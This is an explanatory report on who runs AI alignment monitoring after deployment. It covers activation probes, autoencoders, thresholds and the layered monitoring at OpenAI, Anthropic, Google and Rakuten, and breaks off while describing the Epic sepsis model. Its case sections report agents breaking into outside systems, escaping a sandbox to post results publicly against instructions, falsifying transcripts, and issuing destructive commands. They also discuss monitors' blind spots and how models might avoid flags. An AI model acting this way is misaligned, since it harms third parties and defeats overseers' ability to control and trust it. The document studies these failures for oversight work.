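# Who runs alignment tools after deployment, and what they need to know

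## The tools, the jobs and who has access

Alignment tooling is software for checking or changing whether an AI model behaves as intended. It includes monitors that watch a model continuously, methods for altering its behaviour while it runs, and tools that help with audits, which are bounded investigations of a model for hidden or unwanted behaviour. The operator is the person or team that sets up these tools once a model is in use, reads their output and acts on it. Operators may work for the developer, which trained the model, or for a deployer (also called the client), which uses the model in its own work or products. A third kind of organisation, the vendor, supplies models or monitoring tools to clients.

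Suppose a company uses one of OpenAI's models to build an agent, a model that carries out multi-step tasks with software tools. The company tells the agent to clear duplicate entries from a customer database, and midway through the agent starts deleting whole accounts. According to *Misalignment monitoring*, a page in OpenAI's developer documentation, a monitor at OpenAI reviews the agent's reasoning and actions. The monitor runs a little behind the agent, so some accounts may be gone before it flags anything.

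If the client's software sends its requests with certain settings, OpenAI's system can block the conversation and return an error to the software. With other settings, the agent continues and the system only sends an alert. This monitoring does not cover requests sent through the Chat Completions interface.

The alert contains only an identifier, and the client receives it only if it has set up a server address for alerts. The client's software then has to look up the identifier, using a key with the right permission. The resulting record contains references to the request and the response, a field showing whether OpenAI registered a block, and a reason. The reason gives only a category of concern, and it can be empty, for instance when the client's terms bar OpenAI from retaining its data.

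Someone at the client then has to decide what to do. They match the references to the company's own records, compare what the agent did with what it was supposed to do, and check for damage, because a block doesn't undo what the agent has already done. OpenAI warns that a flag does not establish that the agent went against its instructions, and the accounts may really have been duplicates. Even if they were, the client cannot simply continue, because there is no general way to resume a stopped conversation. OpenAI's own staff have an easier decision. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the monitoring that OpenAI built for an internal long-running model. The system pauses the session and alerts the user, who can review the actions and let the model continue if the alarm was false. The client's decision is harder because the relevant knowledge is split between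 OpenAI, which has the evidence that set off the alert, and the client, which knows what the agent was for.

### The tools

The most familiar monitors read text. It is now common to use a large language model to review an agent's actions, its chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out as it works) or both, according to *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a report from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). After deployment, for example, OpenAI has used models to read real conversations and identify answers that had failed users, based on the users' reactions.

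A text monitor can use only what the model writes. Other tools use activations, the numbers a model computes internally while it processes text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes raw activations as "opaque to a human reader". Something therefore has to turn them into a signal.

An activation probe is a small classifier that does this for one property. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, give the recipe. Engineers collect texts, label each one as harmful or harmless, run them through the model, and record the activations at one of its middle layers. That yields a long vector of numbers for every token, a word or piece of a word. Training then finds a weight for each position in the vector. In the simplest version, the linear probe,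 the score of a text is

score = σ(w · x̄ + b)

where x̄ is the average of the activation vectors over the text, w holds the learned weights, b is a constant, and σ is a function that squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Since the model computes its activations anyway, the probe adds very little cost, whereas a second, equally capable model reading everything could double the bill. Google DeepMind uses probes on its public Gemini models to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. An example closer to alignment is Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), in which that company, a vendor of tools for reading model internals, presents probes for spotting a model that games the scoring of a task.

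A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that splits a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. People then try to label these features. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes an SAE with 32,768 features, eight times the number of values in the original vector. Rakuten, a Japanese internet company, runs a classifier on such features to find personal data in messages to its AI agents. The classifier labels each token as a name, address, phone number, email or none of these. People who receive the labels don't need to know what an SAE is, but someone investigating why the classifier missed an address probably does.

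Steering means changing a model's behaviour by altering its activations while it runs. The best-known public case is Golden Gate Claude, a version of Anthropic's model that brought every conversation round to the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic had fixed the SAE feature for the bridge at a set value (Klu 2026, a software glossary). Unlike the other tools, steering produces no alerts. Its operator chooses a setting and then has to find out what else the setting changed.

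An audit has a beginning and an end. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and METR, an independent evaluator, investigated afterwards. The agents had left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them very long. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that METR spent roughly $400,000 on using AI to analyse them. The auditors then had to consider whether they could trust the AI's analysis.

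### Scores and errors

Most monitors produce a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold, the score above which the monitor raises an alert. Suppose a monitor checks 1,000 messages for personal data and 10 of them contain it. The base rate, the share of all monitored messages that are real cases, is 1%. If the monitor flags 9 of the 10, its recall, the share of real cases that it flags, is 90%. If it also flags 11 of the 990 harmless messages, its false-positive rate is about 1.1%. Its precision, the share of alerts that are real cases, is 9 out of 20, or 45%. So more than half of a monitor's alerts can be false even when it flags very few of the harmless messages.

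Real misbehaviour can be far rarer than in this example. The security company Sophos reports that, after the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a model might have reached the internet. It found three incidents, about one for every 47,000 runs, in which Claude had broken into other organisations' systems.

Lowering the threshold raises recall but brings in more false alarms, and the right setting depends on the job. Rakuten wanted very high recall, because a missed address lets personal data travel further into its systems. At Google DeepMind, Kramár and colleagues instead gave the most weight to avoiding false alarms on ordinary traffic, since requests for help with an attack look much like the everyday work of programmers and defenders. They also describe a compromise with two thresholds, in which the system accepts the probe's classification when the score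 is very low or very high and passes the uncertain cases to a language model.

All these figures hold for the data they were measured on, but they may not hold under distribution shift, when the data a tool is used on differs from the data it was built on. Probes that Google DeepMind trained on short prompts, for example, did badly on long ones. An operator who knows a monitor's recall but not how it was measured can't tell whether the figure applies to their own deployment.

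### Six tasks

Producing a score is one step in monitoring. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a review of 94 academic and industry sources, divides the job into six stages: define, observe, detect, notify, analyse and respond. The review covers machine-learning systems in general, but the stages fit alignment tools well enough.

Defining a monitor means deciding what to measure, what counts as normal and where to set the threshold. People mostly choose the measures by hand, though software may help set the baseline and the threshold. For a text monitor, someone also has to write instructions for the model that reads the text. This work requires some statistics and a good deal of knowledge about what the system is for.

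Observing means collecting the evidence. An engineer connects the system so that it records requests, responses and the steps an agent takes, and someone decides how long to keep the records. That decision can matter a lot later. The client in the opening example could check the alert only against its own logs, because OpenAI's alerts are not a complete history.

Detection needs the least human help of any stage. The software computes scores and compares them with the threshold, and people contribute mostly through the choices they make beforehand. Notification is partly automatic. The software sends alerts, but someone has to check the dashboard. People also have to decide who receives which alerts and who covers for them at night.

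People do most of the analysis. They read logs, look for the cause, and judge whether the finding is real and how serious it is. Analysis starts with triage, which sorts alerts into those to dismiss and those to investigate. To do this, the analyst needs context that the alert rarely includes, such as what the user had asked for and whether the agent had permission.

The last stage is the response. A guardrail can block an output without human approval, but someone with the authority usually has to decide whether to restrict a system, return to an earlier version, retrain the model or restore deleted accounts. Naveed and colleagues count an action as a response only if it changes the system or starts a change, so sending another alert does not qualify. They also stress that monitoring needs data scientists, software and operations engineers, subject experts and managers to work together.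 "The operator" is therefore often several people, and the six tasks may fall to different teams or companies.

### Who can read what

Who does which task depends heavily on access. A developer has its model's weights, the learned numbers that define the model, so it can read the model's activations. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes internal monitoring that starts with activation probes and goes through several layers of AI review before people respond.

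People with access to alignment tools do not always use them. METR's investigators worked from transcripts, and Henry (2026) points out in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that the words "activation" and "interpretability" appear nowhere in their 91-page report. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not either. The transcripts were imperfect evidence, since METR found that the agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of those it checked. Henry concedes that the tools for reading a model's internals over such a long episode are still at an early stage, so it is hard to say how much they would have helped the investigators.

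A client of a closed model, whose developer does not share the weights, usually sees only inputs, outputs, logs and any alerts the developer sends. The client can still run its own text monitors and watch the computers on which an agent works. However, ordinary agent behavior can look like an attack from the outside. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* describes coding agents on customers' machines that install software, automate browsers and try another way when something fails, which triggered security rules written for human intruders.

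Teams without access to a model's weights can partly get around this by probing an open model on the same text. Rakuten's system passes the text its customer-facing model handles to Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model that runs alongside as a "sidecar", and probes the sidecar instead. This works for questions about the text itself, such as whether it contains a phone number. It is a poor substitute for probing the main model when the concern is that the main model is deceiving someone, because it gives no direct view of what that model is computing.

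With open weights, which anyone can download, a client can install probes, SAEs and steering on the main model itself. Some of the parts are free. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic built a tool that translates activations into written descriptions, used it in an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release, and published trained versions for popular open models. But collecting activations from the largest models is a serious engineering problem, the subject of Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, and few clients are likely to have staff who can do it. A client that relies on a vendor's service instead can lose access to it. Goodfire, for example, has retired the demonstration and programming interface for *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*, according to a February 2026 notice on its page.

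Three arrangements follow from this.

| Arrangement | What the tool can read | Who understands the tool | Who knows what the model is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer-run | Text and activations | The developer | The developer for internal use, otherwise the client |
| Client-run | Text, and activations if the weights are open | The client, if it has the staff | The client |
| Vendor-built for a client | Text, and activations of an open model | The vendor, and the client as far as it has learned | The client |

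A developer that monitors its own internal use of a model knows both how the tools work and how the model is used. A client has both kinds of knowledge only if it runs the tools itself, which requires the most from its staff. If it relies on the developer or a vendor instead, it usually needs a handoff, in which one organisation passes a tool, an alert or responsibility to another. For example, Goodfire trained its probes on synthetic data without access to Rakuten's live data, so the people who knew the tool best had not seen the messages it would be used on.

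### Why the evidence has to be borrowed

Little has been published on how well operators do this work. Goodfire's account of the Rakuten system covers the design, training data, recall and cost, but not who at Rakuten sets the threshold, who looks into a missed address, or what training they had. In OpenAI's account of its long-running model, the user decides whether an alarm was false, but there are no figures for how many alarms a user sees or how often the user is right. Many monitoring techniques are also new, and their "efficacy and limits are poorly understood", according to AISI's *Technical primer* (2026).

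Two older kinds of work offer better evidence about people. One is the security operations centre (SOC), a team that watches an organisation's computer systems for attacks, often around the clock. Its analysts triage alerts about rare events and are prone to alert fatigue, which means they become less attentive and careful when there are too many alerts, most of them false. The other is the monitoring of ordinary machine-learning systems, where engineers have long had to choose baselines and thresholds for models whose data keeps changing.

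Neither of the older fields is a perfect match. A SOC analyst who doubts an alert can often check it against something outside the tool, such as a login record or a file on a disk. Someone who sees a high score from a deception probe may have nothing comparable to check, since the transcript can look innocent whether the probe is right or wrong. The older fields' findings about workload and handoff should therefore carry over fairly well, but it is less certain that their findings about how accurately people judge alerts will.

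## Case reports from AI developers that monitor their own models

A developer that monitors its own agents has the easiest version of the operator's job, because the people who gave the agents their tasks are colleagues. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have each described part of how they do this. Most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves, which choose what to publish.

### OpenAI in March 2026

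OpenAI's staff use AI agents to write and run code, and by March 2026 the company was monitoring nearly all of that work with another model, GPT-5.4 Thinking. The monitor received the whole session, including what the agent saw and did and its chain of thought. It rated how serious any misbehaviour was, and the more serious cases went to people for review within 30 minutes. By then the system had run for five months and covered tens of millions of coding sessions, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand, a technology news site.

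A review within half an hour is quick, but it may come too late to stop an agent from deleting many files. A shorter delay could eventually let the monitor check actions before the agent takes them, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand.

About 1,000 sessions set off moderate-severity alerts over the five months. None reached the top level, which is meant for rarer and more serious behaviour such as coherent scheming, in which a model deliberately works against its developer and hides it. The moderate alerts went to members of two teams, Safety Oversight and Security Incident Response and Investigation. They received about seven a day, which sounds manageable for two teams, at least if they did not also receive lower-severity flags. Many of the alerts came from red-teaming, in which OpenAI's staff provoke misbehaviour on purpose, rather than from real incidents.

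The review load was this small because the monitoring model dismissed almost every session. Even if "tens of millions" means only 20 million, the model escalated at most one session in 20,000 at this level, and people couldn't know what was in the rest without reading them. It therefore matters a lot what the monitor missed. As evidence of its coverage, OpenAI reports that it flagged every case employees had separately reported, as well as others. This is a fairly easy test, because employees report only what they notice, and they wouldn't have noticed anything an agent hid successfully. The absence of top-severity alerts is also hard to interpret, since it could mean either that the company had no scheming models or that the monitor failed to recognise one.

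Some critics asked why a model would report a copy of itself. An OpenAI researcher agreed that this was a concern, but said the company ran several monitors over each session, including older models. He added that the main problem so far was agents fixated on finishing their task, and a model with that fault has no obvious reason to protect another one.

Alerts also needed interpretation. In one case, after an automated process had asked a model for the time hundreds of times, the model began to answer with fake user instructions, including one to delete the user's login keys. OpenAI attributed this to extreme confusion. Some outside readers thought the model was trying to make the questions stop. Both had the same transcript, and how serious the case is depends on which explanation is right.

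### What the monitors did not cover

Two episodes in the following months exposed limits in what OpenAI was monitoring. One involved the long-running model, before OpenAI built the monitor that can pause its sessions. Staff had set the model to work on a public benchmark and told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat. The benchmark's own instructions said to submit results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and then submitted its results on GitHub.

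OpenAI paused access to the model. It concluded that checking actions one at a time was not enough, because a series of steps that each look acceptable can have a result nobody would have approved. The new monitor therefore reads the entire session as it develops.

To test it, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved before. The new safeguards caught considerably more than the old ones, and the company rated all the misses as low-severity. In one, the model explored other running machines without a good reason and tried to get into some that belonged to other employees. In another, it issued a command that would have killed every process it had permission to kill, and only a timeout prevented this. A different reviewer might well have rated these cases as more severe. OpenAI does not say who rated the misses or whether a second person checked the ratings.

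The first version of the monitor was deliberately cautious, and OpenAI has since tuned it to interrupt people less often. The monitor therefore has at least two operators, since OpenAI adjusts it for everyone and each user decides whether a particular alarm is false. The user knows the task best, but also has a reason to carry on despite the alarm, because it has stopped their work.

The other episode was the break-in at Hugging Face in July. In a passage of its report that Henry quotes, OpenAI estimated that the monitor it had deployed by the time of the report, if running during the incident, would have caught the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. If that is right, the failure came at the observing stage, because the monitor was not running, rather than from anyone misreading or ignoring an alert.

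OpenAI responded with measures that an analyst who reviews alerts would not normally have the authority to order. According to SecurityWeek, a trade publication, it paused one kind of training for two weeks on models bound for release. It also put its largest planned training run on hold and began rebuilding its research systems so that one compromised job could not open a route to the internet.

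*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reports that outside testers from METR and Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring coverage in 2026. OpenAI says it has fixed the gaps that affected its production safeguards, but the testers have not verified this, according to *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* (Constantin, 2026). The testers examined the system as it stood on July 21, so their findings do not establish how well its successor works.

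### OpenAI in October 2026

By the end of October, OpenAI had put four automated layers, numbered 0 to 3, in front of its human responders.

Layer 0 consists of activation probes. In an earlier description in SecurityWeek, classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token it generates. Software decides whether a stretch of activity looks odd enough to pass on, using a threshold that people have chosen. March's system instead began with a language model reading text.

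Layer 1 is a language model that reviews the case and judges whether it is a real problem, roughly as GPT-5.4 Thinking did in March. Layer 2 is an investigative agent. The reviewer works from the record it receives, but the agent can use tools, so it could in principle open logs or check what else was running at the time. Layer 3 is a further automated investigation. People respond only after these three layers, and OpenAI's stated aim is that they can step in before an incident escalates.

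In March, a human reviewer received a session that one model had flagged. In October, the case may arrive with an AI's investigation already done, and the reviewer has to judge whether it is sound. That requires knowing something about how AI investigators go wrong, as well as what the agent was supposed to be doing.

Errors can also accumulate across layers. If each of the four layers passes on 95% of the real cases it receives, and their errors are independent, the responders will see only about 81% of the real cases (0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81). An operator therefore can't infer the system's recall from the recall of one layer.

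OpenAI checks the system by running the monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, auditing current internal traffic, and having people try to defeat the monitoring. Recorded incidents are useful because the right answer is known, but they only test for problems that have happened before. An audit of current traffic can reveal new problems, but a person or model then has to decide what counts as a miss, which is the same judgement the monitors make.

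Another difficulty is that a model penalised in training whenever a monitor flags it might learn to avoid the flags and carry on with the behaviour. Responders therefore need to agree with the people who train the models on how their findings will be used. With the long-running model, for example, OpenAI turned past failures into new tests, and it reports that improving on those tests led to safer behaviour in use.

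Researchers use the same records as responders. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists monitoring during training and internal use as a way to measure alignment, alongside fixed tests and adversarial audits. Responders need to hear about the worst cases quickly, but researchers checking whether a new model behaves better than the last one need a representative sample, including ordinary sessions in which nothing went wrong.

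OpenAI uses its models to search the reactions of users outside the company for signs of failure. The models also work out what went wrong, according to Sheahan (2026) in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*. The method is meant to find problems that have no probe because nobody had thought to look for them.

### Anthropic's investigations

Anthropic's accounts cover more of what happens after an incident. In July 2026 the company reported three break-ins by Claude. The models were taking cybersecurity tests with some safeguards deliberately switched off, and an outside company's misconfigured test environment had let them reach the internet. A few days later AISI reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during AISI's own testing, for which the testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

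Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) announced an in-depth analysis by the company and a planned independent review by METR. It provisionally attributed the trouble partly to a failure of operational security and partly to the models' motivated reasoning (reasoning towards a convenient conclusion) and willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. These problems need people with different expertise. A security engineer can close the route to the internet, but is unlikely to know why a model reasoned its way to using it.

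At Anthropic, researchers handle that question. The alignment team's page, *Alignment*, lists an assessment of the cybersecurity incidents among the team's work, along with an October report on unintended actions during tests and internal use. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the interpretability team, which studies what models compute internally, has also recently put a lot of effort into such investigations, including those into the cybersecurity incidents and the AISI case.

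According to Goodfire, the investigation of the cybersecurity incidents involved 481 million transcripts, too many for people to read. At one minute per transcript, one person would need about 4,000 working years, and some transcripts are far too long to read in a minute. Software has to do the first reading and pick out the few transcripts that researchers review.

Investigators examine a model's internals to learn why it acted. In Lindsey's account, they often need to know what the model was "thinking" at the time, or which parts of its situation drove the decision. A transcript may not answer either question. For instance, if a model attacks a real company's server during a test, it matters whether the model believed the server was part of the exercise. What the model wrote is evidence of what it believed, but the model may have left something out.

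In an earlier case, Anthropic's researchers used a model's internals to answer such a question. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, they put it through 100 scenarios built to tempt it into misbehaving. Henry recounts that the model misbehaved in none of them, but in more than 80% it said that it suspected a test. To find out whether this was causing the good behaviour, the researchers looked for directions in the model's activations that seemed to represent the suspicion, partly by comparing how the model processed a statement that a scenario was fictional with a statement that it was real. Then they steered the model away from those directions and ran the scenarios again.

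The steered model voiced less suspicion of being tested. It misbehaved in up to 8 or 9% of scenarios with some of the directions, but in 5% or less in most settings. Steering along random directions had neither effect, an important check because any large enough disturbance might have made the model behave oddly. Even the highest rate was below that of the model's predecessor, which had misbehaved in about 11% of scenarios. Anthropic concluded that recognising a test had mostly reminded the model of its principles, and did not take the result as a sign of scheming.

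This audit took place before release, but it gives a fair picture of the skills involved. The researchers had to think of a rival explanation for a perfect score, find candidate directions, decide how hard to push along them, include a control, and resist the most alarming interpretation of the result. Someone trained to triage security alerts would have little practice in most of these tasks.

The interpretability team's new agenda is half investigation and half monitoring, in particular catching misaligned behaviour that the model doesn't put into words. Lindsey's practical reason for the monitoring is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has reported that the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If this continues, monitors that read text will have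 less evidence to work with. The team has moved much of its effort from a long-term attempt to understand models completely to work that could help with safety now or within 6 to 18 months.

Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers made a similar change a year earlier. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Smith and colleagues describe moving away from ambitious reverse-engineering and towards problems the team can help solve directly. In a passage Henry quotes, they wrote that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", such as those of agents reasoning at length in complicated environments. Anthropic's researchers may have made progress since, but a team planning to rely on such techniques should expect some investigations to end without a clear answer.

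Outside investigators depend on the developer for both access to the model and computing capacity. In its inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in, METR had to handle 1.2 million file fragments from the agents' message board in addition to the transcripts. Its investigators repeatedly had to ask OpenAI to raise the limit on how much text their AI tools could process. The limit rose from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million by their last visit, according to Hall and Thompson. An organisation that wants an outside review therefore has to plan for computing capacity as well as documents and interviews.

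### Google's move from research to production

Google's account is mostly about responding to known problems. On Google's podcast for site reliability engineers, who keep large services running, a technical lead and a product manager on Gemini safety say that researchers used to have time to run experiments and write up the results. Now they watch how a released model behaves and repair it as quickly as they can, though a repair can cause another problem.

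Much of the material concerns harmful content, such as instructions for making bombs, rather than disobedient agents. But the description of the available repairs applies to both and gives unusually specific times.

| Repair | Time needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Block the exact wording of a bad request | Very quick | Fails as soon as the wording changes |
| Change the written instructions that the model receives | Possible at any time | Models don't always follow instructions |
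| Change a filter, or the instructions of a model that acts as one | Possible more or less at once | People find ways around it |
| Train the model on one narrow problem | A couple of hours, and a couple more to deploy | Needs specialist tools and staff |
| Run a small extra round of ordinary training | Weeks | Too slow for an urgent problem |

Google's team considers the fourth repair the only new one. It teaches the model to recognise a whole type of request, so the repair still works when somebody rephrases a request. The need for this kind of repair is also why researchers now work so close to the live service. An operations engineer can block a phrase, but changing the model safely within hours requires someone who understands its training.

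Problems remain difficult to find. Users press the thumbs-down button or complain on social media, but the product manager calls this a very partial view of what people experience. Conversations can be long and spread over several sessions, so even someone who reads the logs may lack the context to judge them. There is also no sharp line between a safety problem and a quality problem, and the technical lead gives flattery as an example. Drawing that line is hard to explain in a manual for a new operator because, according to the technical lead, people learn it from experience and from colleagues.

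The two also say that reliability engineers need the safety team to let them see everything the model was shown. In a large product, several people write parts of the instructions and software adds material from various sources, so the model can receive contradictory instructions. An engineer who sees only the user's question and the bad answer will probably blame the model, when the cause is a contradiction that a colleague could fix in minutes. They also recommend a short list of test questions, aimed at the worst possible failures, to run after every change.

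Each client needs its own definition of safe behaviour, because a hospital may need detailed medical answers that would be wrong for a game aimed at children. The technical lead says that he speaks "every once in a while" to the Google staff who deal with clients, and that the systems offered to clients are still maturing. A client with its own AI engineers can train an open model to meet its needs, but it has to repeat the work for every new model.

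### Who does the work

At OpenAI and Anthropic, researchers build the tools and models do the first review. Security staff respond to urgent cases at OpenAI, and researchers get involved again when someone needs to know why a model acted as it did. At Google, researchers also fix many of the problems. An agent's user sometimes becomes an operator too, as with OpenAI's long-running model, but users don't learn how the monitor works just by using the agent.

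This division makes sense, but it creates handoffs even inside one company. Rein and Kaufman interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers across OpenAI's monitoring, safety-systems and security teams. A security responder who receives an odd probe score may need help from the researcher who built the probe, who may in turn need help from the employee who started the agent. These colleagues can at least talk without a contract between them, which a client and a vendor cannot always do.

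There appears to be no public information on how many people review alerts at any of the three companies, or on how their shifts work. The dozen interviewees are about the closest thing to a published staffing figure, but they are only the people two visitors spoke to. OpenAI's remark that its monitor would have "paged" the security team implies that someone is on call, but the remark doesn't show how many people share the duty or whether an alignment researcher is available overnight. If none is, a security analyst may have to judge alone whether an agent is confused or hostile.

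The companies have also said little about how they train reviewers, or how often two reviewers agree when they rate the same case. A company could measure agreement fairly easily by giving the same 100 alerts to two people separately, comparing their ratings, and seeing which kinds of case they disagree on. Until someone publishes such a comparison, we know how OpenAI's monitor rated the sessions behind its 1,000 moderate alerts, but not whether a second careful person would have rated them the same way.

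## Case reports of tools built by a vendor and run by a client

The best-described case of a client running a vendor's tool that reads activations is probably the filter for personal data that Goodfire built for Rakuten. Hospitals have worked with vendors' prediction tools for longer, and independent researchers have measured how well one of them performed.

### Rakuten's filter for personal data

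The filter had to check every message that users sent to Rakuten's AI agents, in English and Japanese, so it had to be cheap to run. It also had to work on real messages after training only on synthetic ones, because training on real messages would have meant using customers' personal data.

Goodfire first trained an SAE on a middle layer of the sidecar, Llama 3.1 8B. The engineers then ran the synthetic messages through the sidecar and trained the classifier on the resulting SAE features, a combination they call an SAE probe. For comparison, they trained ordinary probes directly on the activations.

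The SAE probe reached an F1 score of 96%. F1 combines precision and recall into one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

When Goodfire instead gave the same Llama model written instructions to find the personal data, the score was only 51%. The model's activations evidently held a lot of information that didn't show up in its answers. Some larger models given only written instructions did about as well as the probe, but GPT-5 Mini cost about 10 times as much and Claude Opus 4.1 about 500 times as much. Both models date from 2025, so the gap may be different now.

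An operator can't tell from an F1 score alone how much the filter misses. With perfect precision, an F1 of 96% would mean a recall of about 92% (0.96 / 1.04), and the filter would miss about 77 of every 1,000 pieces of personal data. With perfect recall, a filter with the same F1 would miss none, and all its errors would be false alarms. Rakuten cared most about misses, so Goodfire also compared the methods on recall.

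Goodfire tested the probes on three sets of messages. The first resembled the training data, the second mixed in synthetic messages that looked more like Rakuten's, and the third consisted of real messages. The SAE probe lost much less recall on the real messages than the ordinary activation probes did. This surprised Goodfire, because earlier research had mostly found that SAEs did not help probes work on unfamiliar data. The company suggests several possible reasons, including the large difference between synthetic and real messages and the amount of Japanese, which Llama 3.1 8B does not officially support. The SAE probe did not beat the ordinary one on English-only data, so a client whose customers all write in English shouldn't assume that Rakuten's choice would suit it.

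A simpler tool did at least as well as the SAE probe. Goodfire fine-tuned DeBERTa, a language model much smaller than the sidecar, by training it further on this one task. DeBERTa equalled the probe when a hit had to cover exactly the right words, and did better when a hit had to cover only half of a name or address. Which measure matters depends on what the client does with a hit. If the software deletes only the flagged words, half an address can still get through, but if it holds back the whole message, a partial hit is enough.

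Goodfire acknowledges that fine-tuning is the better choice in some settings, but argues for probes mainly because they are easier to extend. Once the sidecar is running, a client can add a probe for another kind of data at almost no extra running cost and without affecting the existing probes. Extending a fine-tuned model means training it again and checking that it still performs its original task. This argument is reasonable, but it holds only if the client has, or can call, someone who knows how to train a new probe.

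Goodfire sells this kind of technology, so it has an interest in the result, but its account is more credible because it includes a comparison in which its product did not perform best. The account ends with Rakuten deploying the SAE probe and leaves out most of what an operator would want to know.

The right threshold depends on how much harm a missed address does and how much a wrongly deleted word annoys a customer. Rakuten should judge both, but the account doesn't name a person or team who does.

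It also doesn't explain who looks for misses. Someone may notice a false alarm when an agent responds oddly to a message with a word missing, but a missed phone number causes no visible error. To find misses, somebody has to read a sample of the messages that the filter passed, which exposes them to the personal data the filter is supposed to catch. Someone must have labelled real messages for the original test, presumably at Rakuten, since Goodfire had no access to the live data. That person or team would be a natural choice to repeat the test.

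The third omission is retraining. Customers may start pasting in delivery labels or writing addresses in a new format, and Rakuten may also want to catch bank details. Goodfire could produce new synthetic data and train another probe, but it would need to know what the real messages now look like. Rakuten has those messages but might not have the people to train a probe. The account doesn't cover how the two companies would divide this work, or whether Goodfire has a continuing duty to do it.

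### Goodfire's researchers inside OpenAI

Goodfire has a different arrangement with OpenAI. On November 16, 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four organisations would examine its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company: Goodfire, METR, Apollo Research (which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models) and Transluce (a nonprofit research lab).

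Goodfire will send interpretability researchers to OpenAI along with its software. According to OpenAI's statement, quoted in part in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the Goodfire researchers' main objective is "training run monitoring, debugging, and alignment", and their findings are primarily for OpenAI's own researchers. Goodfire's probes for reward hacking, published in September, seem an obvious candidate for this work. Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns.

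With Rakuten, Goodfire had to guess what the real data looked like. Its researchers at OpenAI should be able to see what a tool does on the actual model, and the person explaining an odd score may have built the tool. OpenAI also has many researchers who can question the explanation. A typical client has neither advantage. But the work at OpenAI mostly concerns models in training, so it won't show how well a vendor's experts can support a product that customers are already using.

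The arrangement also raises a question of independence. Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work, which he welcomes as extra help for OpenAI but distinguishes from outside evaluation. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other leaders had already spoken with Goodfire several times in the summer, while OpenAI staff were trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches. Goodfire reportedly turned down the acquisition. OpenAI's interest suggests that even a leading developer thought it had too few people who could explain a model's behaviour from its internals.

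Experts placed inside a company may still lack the local knowledge they need. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack. She says employees help outsiders find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to staff not on the approved list, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

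Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* shows more clearly how such terms work in practice, though Goodfire's may differ. For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff can use a handful of OpenAI's models, read their raw chains of thought, and review selected alignment tests and many transcripts. They can request more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused, and how this affected its conclusions. Disagreements go first to a named contact at OpenAI, then to executives and a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also approach the committee directly.

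A client could borrow much of Transluce's terms for a contract with a vendor, although Transluce's staff are there to assess, not to keep a tool running. The terms specify who can see what, who decides about further access, and where disputes go. Recording refused requests is particularly useful because later readers can then tell whether the investigators found nothing or were unable to look.

### The Epic sepsis model

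Few clients could have a vendor's researchers on site. A hospital that buys a prediction tool typically receives software, some documentation and a support contact, and its own staff have to work out whether the tool suits their patients.

The best-known example is a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat quickly. Epic Systems, an American company whose software many hospitals use for patient records, built the model to calculate each patient's risk every 15 minutes. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. In its own documents, Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

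In *External validation of a widely implemented proprietary sepsis prediction model in hospitalized patients*, Wong and colleagues (2021) tested the model using records from 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. They compared the model's scores for each stay with whether the patient had developed sepsis according to clinical criteria. Sepsis had occurred in 2,552 stays, or about 7%.

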